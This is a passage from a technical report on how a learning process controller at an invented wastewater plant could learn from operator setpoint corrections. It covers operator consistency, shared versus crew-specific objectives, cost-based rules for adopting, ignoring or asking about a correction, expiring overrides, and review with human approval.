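| Second | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Third | 1.6, 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8, 0.6 |

The first and second operators want the same thing but differ in consistency, while the third wants something else. This interpretation assumes that all three care equally strongly overall.

In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) sketch a way to measure βᵢ separately. They study households that are paid to change when they use electricity. A person chooses between two options that are identical except for the payment, and the log odds of choosing the better-paid one equal βᵢ times the difference in payment. Someone who takes an extra euro 88% of the time has a βᵢ of 2 per euro. The method may not suit operators, because almost anyone would take the extra euro every time, which would reveal little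 about how carefully they choose an oxygen setpoint.

People seem to differ by degree in how consistent they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the variation in people's judgements within a theme with the variation expected from random answers. Most people varied less than the random baseline, but there was no separate cluster of unreliable people. It therefore seems better to draw each operator's βᵢ from a continuous range than to sort operators into good and bad.

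One βᵢ per operator may still be too simple. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* reports substantial differences in β between demographic groups and contexts in PRISM, a collection of language model conversations rated by people from 75 countries. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes the limits of using one number for all contexts.

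### Two consistent people who look careless

The six raises and four reductions that gave a β of about 0.3 may have come from people with different aims. A log that names the operators can test this. Suppose one operator made all six raises and another made all four reductions. The model can then give the first operator an ammonia objective and the second an energy objective, each with β = 2. The ten decisions are about 10,000 times as probable under this model as under a single ammonia objective with β = 0.3. The ratio is still about 4,000 when we average over the possible objectives instead of choosing the best ones after seeing the decisions.

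A simpler check needs no model of choice. If the decisions did not depend on the operator, the chance that all six raises came from the operator who made six decisions would be 1 in 210. The low β therefore reflected disagreement between two consistent operators, unless one of them happened to work on all the nights when the sludge settled badly.

The same thing happens when people choose between language model answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A model trained on both sets of choices scores the two answers almost equally, which suits neither user. With two opposed operators, a hierarchical model should estimate a weak shared objective and a large variance between operators. That result is more useful than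 a mild plant-wide preference for ammonia margin, which neither operator has.

### A shared task and personal strategies

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split objectives in a similar way for robots. They wrote the objective as a reward instead of a cost:

reward for strategy *i* = shared task reward + αᵢ × strategy reward.

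Neural networks represented both rewards. Training penalized large strategy rewards, so anything that helped explain every strategy tended to end up in the task reward.

The tests used two simulated machines whose true task rewards were known. One was a cart that balanced a pole using 20 strategies, such as leaning the pole to one side. The other was a one-legged robot that moved forward by hopping or crawling. The comparison method learned a single reward from all the demonstrations.

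| Correlation with the true task reward | Split rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Moving forward | 0.943 | 0.89 |

The gain was much larger with 20 strategies than with two, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The method recovered the pole-balancing strategies better than learning each one alone did, with an average correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.64. Pooling helped because the estimate of each strategy could use information about the task from the others.

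In a third test, ten people guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After training, the robot hit 83% of the balls. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the result shows that the robot learned to play but not that the split was correct.

Chen and colleagues gave the method a label for each strategy and assumed that every demonstrator was nearly optimal at the shared task. In a plant, crew names could serve as the labels. The assumption about skill is riskier, because if most crews run the tank inefficiently in the same way, the method will learn that inefficiency as part of the shared task.

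### Do individual terms improve predictions?

An offset for each operator, like any added term, cannot worsen the fit to past corrections, so the fairer test is whether the offsets improve predictions of corrections the model has not seen. In the running example, they should reduce the typical error in predicting a crew's next correction from about 0.36 to 0.31 mg/L. Two recent studies of personal preferences used this kind of test and got opposite results.

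*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 631 people's choices between pairs of computer-generated images. It models each person's weights on 50 dimensions of visual style as the shared weights plus an individual departure. Individual weights correctly predicted 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more of people's unseen choices than shared weights did, and overall accuracy was about 77%.

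Estimating the shared and individual parts together added 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 training choices and 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It added nothing for people with 11 to 20, who should have benefited most. But the version without joint estimation already pulled each person's weights towards a common set, so these figures probably understate the value of pooling.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of split to choices between language-model answers. On the Community Alignment data set, the shared part raised accuracy by 3 points over an existing model. The individual parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, and they didn't help on the PRISM data set either.

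Eldagla and colleagues then checked whether their method could find individual preferences. They simulated 60 people with known and often opposed tastes. One shared set of weights predicted 52% of these people's choices, barely better than guessing, while each person's own weights predicted 91%. When the researchers planted two opposed preferences in the real PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can detect strong differences, but the real data might contain weaker ones or differences that the method's features do not capture.

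Eldagla and colleagues tested their predictions on whole held-out turns of conversation, so the same text could not appear in both training and testing. Bai and colleagues held out individual pairs of images. If related pairs appeared in both training and testing, some of the apparent gain may come from familiar subject matter instead of taste. A plant should hold out whole shifts, because corrections from the same shift share weather, sludge and alarms.

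The evidence on new people is also mixed. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to estimate one person's weights. But Eldagla and colleagues, who include Freedman, found that fitting a new person from five comparisons was 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights alone, and that even 50 comparisons gave no advantage. A controller would probably do best to start a new operator with the shared estimate and add an offset only as evidence builds up.

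*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for learning individual preferences efficiently when the learner must also discover the features. Together, people's weights must cover every feature direction that could change the best choice. A simple learner's total loss then stays bounded however long it runs, whereas without this coverage the loss keeps growing, at least slowly, for every learner of a broad type. If no crew at a plant gives any weight to settling, a learner cannot find out from their corrections how settling matters, and it will be unprepared for a new crew that cares about it.

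### Plants with several operating modes

In the closest work on process control, *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) learned objectives from a mixture of operating modes without labels showing which records came from which mode. They simulated two reactors with two modes each. The modes differed in chemistry in the first reactor and in temperature setpoint in the second, where the setpoint rose from 88 to 90 °C in one mode and fell to 86 °C in the other.

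For each experiment, Lin and colleagues shuffled 2,112 records of a controller at work. One neural network guessed the mode of each record, and others learned a reward and a control rule that depended on that guess. The resulting controllers followed the correct pattern in each mode, with a small remaining error in temperature. The researchers plotted these results but did not report how often the first network identified the mode correctly.

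Automatic controllers produced all the records, so the study contains no operators or personal styles. If two crews preferred 86 and 90 °C, their records could look the same as the two modes of the second reactor. The method would probably separate the records, but the results would not show whether the plant had two modes or two kinds of crew. The model needs crew names and plant conditions as separate inputs, with data from several crews in each mode.

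### When the parts cannot be separated

If crew C works only nights, an analyst cannot use the log to separate the crew's offset from a night effect. A hierarchical model will still divide the crew's departure of −0.3 mg/L between the two. If the analyst has assumed that crew offsets and night effects vary by similar amounts, the model will divide it about equally, whatever their true sizes. The analyst can test whether the split depends on this assumption by changing the assumption and refitting the model.

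Shared logins can hide real differences between crews. Suppose crews A and C use each other's logins so often that half of each crew's corrections appear under the other's name. Both would then seem to average +0.35. The four crew averages would differ by less than expected from chance alone, so the estimated between-crew variance would fall to zero. The spread within crews A and C would rise from 0.30 to 0.39 mg/L, so two steady crews with different aims would look erratic and seem to share the same aim. Taking crew names from a reliable duty roster avoids this.

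With very few crews, the model gives almost no information about what crews share. If the plant had only crews A and C, the 95% interval for the shared shift would run from −2.8 to +3.5 mg/L, which is wider than the range of sensible setpoints. The analyst could still describe what each crew does.

A habit or bias that every operator learned is the hardest problem, because it doesn't change the differences between crews. Suppose a trainer taught every operator to add 0.3 mg/L to allow for a faulty sensor that technicians have since replaced. Without this habit, the crews' average corrections would be +0.3, +0.2, −0.2 and +0.1 mg/L, and the shared shift would be 0.1 mg/L. With it, every crew's average is 0.3 mg/L higher, so the offsets are unchanged but the model estimates a shared shift of 0.4 mg/L.

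Adding more crews taught by the same trainer would make this error worse. The interval from four crews, 0.06 to 0.74, includes the true value of 0.1, but the interval from 20 crews, 0.27 to 0.53, would exclude it.

Crews from other plants could help if they had different trainers. The model would then have another level, with a component common to all the plants, an offset for each plant and an offset for each crew within it. A large plant offset could reflect a local habit, but it could also come from different sewage or tanks. Operators who trained elsewhere and then joined the plant are a better comparison because they work with the same tanks, provided that the analyst uses corrections they made before picking up the local routine.

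## What should a controller learn from a correction it cannot classify?

When crew A raises the invented plant's oxygen setpoint from 1.5 to 2.1 mg/L, the controller should apply the change at once. It can decide separately, once it has better evidence, whether to recommend more oxygen tomorrow or to other crews.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller that was trained in a simulator and then ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. If the temperature in the middle of a storage tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), an older rule-based controller takes over until the temperature recovers. The learning controller then resumes with the same objective. This override is automatic, but an operator's override could work the same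 way.

### Adopt, ignore or ask

Let *p* be the probability that a correction reflects a real requirement that the controller's objective leaves out. To adopt the correction is to build it into future recommendations. To ignore it is to obey tonight and recommend 1.5 again tomorrow. Suppose that wrongly ignoring a requirement costs 100, because sooner or later nobody will be there to make the correction. Wrongly adopting one costs 10 in wasted power, and asking the crew costs 2. If the crew's answer is always right, the expected costs are

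adopt: 10 × (1 − *p*)

ignore: 100 × *p*

ask: 2.

If the controller doesn't ask, it should adopt the correction when *p* exceeds 10/110, or about 0.09. Asking is better than ignoring the correction when *p* is above 0.02, and better than adopting it when *p* is below 0.8. At *p* = 0.2, for example, the expected loss is 8 from adopting, 20 from ignoring and 2 from asking.

Real answers are less reliable. In Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a scripted stand-in for a human gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, give a formula for this situation. With the same percentages, the cost of asking becomes

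2 + 0.15 × (the lower of the costs of adopting and ignoring) + 0.05 × (100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)).

The middle term covers unhelpful answers, after which the controller has to choose on its own. The last term covers wrong answers, which the controller follows, making a mistake. Asking is now best only when *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.46.

*p* should come from the plant's own record. If staff investigated the last 60 unexplained corrections and found a lasting reason for 12 of them, *p* for the next one is about 0.2. A language model's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. Pathak and Krishna asked six models to diagnose simulated robot failures from camera images and found that the models' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. In three of the six cases they examined, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first cut how often the models chose it from at least 78%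 to at most 6%.

### When the requirement may concern safety

Suppose wrongly ignoring a requirement costs 1,000 instead of 100. If the controller doesn't ask, it should now adopt the correction when *p* exceeds about 0.01. If answers are always right, asking is best when *p* is between 0.002 and 0.8. With the imperfect answers above, asking is best only between about 0.003 and 0.10, because a crew member might wrongly say that a requirement isn't real. Above 0.10, the controller should adopt the correction first, and staff can investigate while it is in force.

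This applies to corrections that add margin. When an operator lowers the minimum oxygen level or relaxes a limit, the dangerous mistake is to adopt the change. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, works out the equivalent rule for robots that must execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking about one costs 2, while executing a clear instruction costs nothing and asking about one costs 1. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds

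(20 − 2) / ((20 − 2) + (1 − 0)) = 18/19,

or about 95%. In tests with three small language models and written instructions, Derner's system executed none of the 142 unsafe ones.

A simpler policy would let the controller learn to tighten a safety limit, but never to loosen one without an engineer's approval. Alarm software already makes a similar distinction. AVEVA's *Shelve alarms* (2024) explains that operators can *shelve* an alarm, which hides it temporarily, but by default only if its severity is medium or low.

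### When operators tire of questions

A question burdens the crew more when they are busy or have already answered several. As that burden grows, the range of *p* in which asking is worthwhile shrinks from both ends. The table assumes that answers are always right.

| Cost of asking | Ignore if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Adopt if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
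| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | never | 0.09 |

Pathak and Krishna calculated that a robot should ask when the probability that its diagnosis is right falls below 0.82 if the penalty for asking is 1, below 0.59 if it is 3 and below 0.24 if it is 6. At a penalty of 10, it should never ask. But the language models asked at about the same rate when the penalty quadrupled.

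One remedy for fatigue is to space the questions out. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty for interrupting someone that is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. If that penalty started at 10 in the plant and fell by 1 an hour, a correction with *p* = 0.3 would justify a question only after three hours, when the penalty had fallen to 7, the expected penalty for adopting the correction.

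Asking is also less useful when mistakes are easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only when it expects the answer to improve the result by enough. In household planning it satisfied people's preferences 13 to 15% better than a model trained to ask questions, and asked a fifth as many. When people could easily correct it afterwards, it calculated that asking was not always efficient. If a crew will always be there to repeat a correction, the loss from wrongly ignoring it might be 3 instead of 100, and asking would be best only for *p* between 0.67 and 0.8. But a crew can repeat a correction in time only if it notices the problem, and poor settling may take days to appear.

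Sometimes the controller can check a fact without asking anyone. Cheng and colleagues simulated a household agent that is told, for example, that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, and can accept the claim, reject it, look in the cabinet or ask the speaker. Using data on where objects are usually kept, the agent made 4 errors in 308 trials, compared with 32 for a version that relied on the data alone. It had no clear cost advantage over a version that could ask but not look. The study had no human participants. A plant controller could similarly check the maintenance record for a faulty sensor before interrupting the crew, but it could not learn from any record how much margin the crew wants.

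### Slower and steadier updates

The simplest protection against misleading corrections is to learn only a little from each correction. If the controller moves its recommendation a tenth of the way towards every setpoint an operator enters, and those entries have a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/L, the recommendation will eventually vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07 mg/L. Moving halfway each time raises that to about 0.17 mg/L.

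Small updates average out random variation, but not a crew's routine. If crew A happens to make the next ten corrections and enters 2.1 each time, the recommendation will climb from 1.5 to about 1.9. Crew C, which usually wants 1.6, will then have to correct it downwards. It is safer to store the corrections and update the objective only when crews make the same change without conferring, or when someone has established the reason for the correction. Until then, crew A has to repeat its correction.

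Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, redesigned the update itself. An ordinary learner changes its weights θ to θ + α*g*, where *g* is the change that the correction suggests and α sets the speed of learning. If the person's true weights are θ∗, the update brings the learner closer to them only if

α‖*g*‖² < 2(θ∗ − θ) · *g*.

If a single weight should be 0.8 and is now 0.5, any increase smaller than 0.6 brings it closer. An increase of 0.7 would take it to 1.2, further from 0.8 than it started. StROL uses a neural network to calculate a term that it adds to *g*. The network trains on simulated people who make random errors and whose objectives the designer considers likely, and it learns to satisfy the condition for as many of their corrections as possible.

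Twelve people then taught three tasks to a real robot arm carrying a cup. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with two earlier methods, and its final behaviour was closer to the ideal. One of the earlier methods ignored corrections that fitted no known feature. The designer's list of likely objectives included two of the three tasks. In simulations where people's objectives were not on the list, StROL did no better than the alternatives.

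That limitation would matter in the invented plant, because a designer who considered only energy and ammonia could train an update rule that turns a crew's concern about settling into a firm preference for ammonia margin. Mehta and colleagues also warn that if the added term is too strong, people may be unable to teach the robot anything outside the expected objectives.

### Teaching the controller a missing feature

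In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when low confidence suggests a missing objective, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature instead of discarding the correction. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to a safe distance away. The learner assumes that the feature's value falls along this path, and allows for human error by treating each pair of points as a Boltzmann choice. Every pair is a training example, so an average path of 39 points supplies 741 examples. The robot adds the new feature to its list, then uses the original correction to learn how much weight the feature should have.

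This method produced more accurate objectives than learning from complete demonstrations when an expert taught a real robot arm. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten paths for each feature. Their results were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random guesses. But the researchers had told them which features to teach, so the study does not show that people can identify the feature behind their own corrections. Bobu and colleagues expect difficulty with sharp limits, which may be cumbersome to demonstrate, and with abstract ideas such as comfort.

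Operators can't physically demonstrate good settling, but they could rank past days from the worst settling to the best. Ranking seven days would give the learner 21 pairs to compare. This would help only if the controller's data included something related to settling, such as laboratory results. Even then, if settling had been worst on the days with the heaviest load, the learner might infer a preference about load instead of settling.

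Editing the surroundings can help with that confusion, as it did for one model when Ngui and colleagues moved the laptop instead of the robot. They also taught a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot carried an open cup. The model Bobu and colleagues had used received no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same preference for open and closed cups. Two of the newer models made almost no error with the closed cup.

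On a training simulator, a plant could hold the setpoint at 1.5 mg/L and let a crew change the load, the temperature and the settling result until they would no longer correct the setpoint. If improving the settling result is enough to satisfy them, settling is the missing feature. The value at which they stop also shows how bad settling must be before they want more air.

### Recording the reason

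Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, have people describe in words why they took over from a robot, and give each correction a type. A vision-language model then proposes a rule for each type, in the form

cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term).

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how far the robot is from what the person wanted, the task term keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ sets the balance between them. The system checks the rule against every correction of the same type. In each case, the cost must be higher just before the takeover than during it, and high enough beforehand to trigger the rule. If the rule fails on any correction, the model revises it.

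On a simulated coffee-mug task, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a robot retrained on at least as many corrections. In another test, a rule learned from a single correction prevented collisions with a coffee machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. Bahety and colleagues did not test the method without the written reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. After a set number of failed revisions, the system keeps its latest rule. A plant should pass that rule to an engineer instead.

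The same check could expose careless labels in a control room. Suppose crew A labelled all ten of its corrections "settling", although the sludge was settling well when it made two of them. A rule that applied only in poor settling would not explain those two, so the analyst would know which entries to ask about.

A gate also reduces the loss from adopting a wrong rule. If the rule applies only when sludge settles badly, and that happens one night in five, an unnecessary rule wastes power only on those nights. The loss from wrongly adopting it might then be 2 instead of 10. In that case the controller should adopt the rule whenever *p* exceeds about 0.02, and asking a question that carries a loss of 2 is never worthwhile.

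Plant software collects reasons for some operator actions. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List*, a guide to water-control software, describes a reason type and optional notes for shelving an alarm. In Rockwell Automation's *Shelve Alarm dialog box*, the reason is an optional comment that starts out empty. The forecasters' poor record of explaining their adjustments suggests that operators may well leave such a box blank. A short list of codes is quicker to use, and each code could determine what happens next.

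| Reason selected | When the correction ends | What the controller may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads wrongly | A technician recalibrates it | The sensor's error, but nothing about the objective |
| A laboratory result | The next result arrives | A possible new feature |
| An expected storm | The flow returns to normal | The value of a forecast |
| Too little margin | The next review | New weights, if other crews agree |
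| None given | The end of the shift | Nothing until someone asks |

### Letting corrections expire

Alarm shelving also offers a model for ending corrections. According to exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, the alarm management standards ISA-18.2-2016 and IEC 62682 require control systems to provide it. In Rockwell's software, a shelved alarm returns automatically after at most 480 minutes by default, which is one eight-hour shift. Rubicon's software lets operators extend the period but counts the maximum from when they first shelved the alarm, so they can't keep extending it. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a standard for exchanging industrial data, describes both timed shelving and shelving that ends when the alarm condition clears.

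Crew A's forgotten override outlasted the sensor fault by ten days. An expiry tied to the recalibration would have ended it that day, and one at the end of each shift would have ended it within 12 hours unless the next crew renewed it. A renewal is also a new decision, so it is better evidence of a preference than a setting that nobody touched, although renewing can become a habit.

Letting a correction expire can do harm if it lowers the oxygen at 04:00 while the sludge is still settling badly. The controller should therefore warn the crew before the correction expires and, if nobody responds, keep whichever setting leaves more margin.

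Stricter rules apply when staff bypass a safety system. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, says that operators must know the longest time a bypass may last, and that the plant must review this information regularly. Ordinary settings often get less attention. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next as a common problem, and attributes this to a lack of procedures for managing changes.

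A regular review of renewed corrections, with someone from every crew, would be one such procedure. Each person should write down a preferred setting and the reason for it before the discussion, so that people don't agree just out of deference to the most senior operator.

### Industrial systems that train on takeovers

Some industrial robots already learn from operators' actions. In *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), a robot learned to insert electrical connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance, and an operator could take control at any time by holding down a button. Within three hours, the robot was reliable and faster than the skilled person who had demonstrated the task. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes similar training, in which an expert takes over when the robot seems unlikely to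 recover by itself.

The connector robot could outperform its teacher because a separate program judged whether each connector was in place. As with Q-OIL, the takeovers suggested how to reach a goal that was already fixed. A crew that raises an oxygen setpoint, however, may disagree with the goal itself. The Darmstadt controller did not learn its goal from corrections either. Its designers used the old rule-based control as a reference to weight aims that have no price, such as avoiding frequent switching.

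### One crew's routine or a constraint only operators know

If the controller mistakenly adopts crew A's routine of 2.1 mg/L, crew A stops making corrections and other crews may be too busy to lower the setpoint, so the lack of corrections in the log can soon look like approval from everyone. To check for this, the plant could restore the old recommendation on some nights when the sludge is settling well and see which crews raise it.

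Dismissing a real constraint can be just as hard to detect, because crew A's extra air may be what keeps the sludge from bulking. Bulking then becomes a problem when the people who know about it retire or change shifts.

The number of crews that agree on a correction does not show whether it reflects a real preference or a habit. At the plant with the controller PC117, two crews would have outvoted Crew 3, the only crew that had seen the controller oscillate. A routine that every crew learned from the same trainer would have unanimous support. Reviewers should ask what a dissenting crew has seen, and what the others would expect to happen if they stopped making the correction.

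The costs in the decision rule favour adopting doubtful corrections, which accumulate over the years. If the controller adopts 50 corrections that each have a *p* of 0.2, about 40 of them will be unnecessary, at a total cost of 400. Ignoring all 50 would cost 1,000, and asking about them would cost 100 if the answers were right. Adopting them also leaves the plant with about 40 unnecessary margins that nobody can explain. Adopted requirements therefore need a recorded reason and a review date as much as temporary overrides do.
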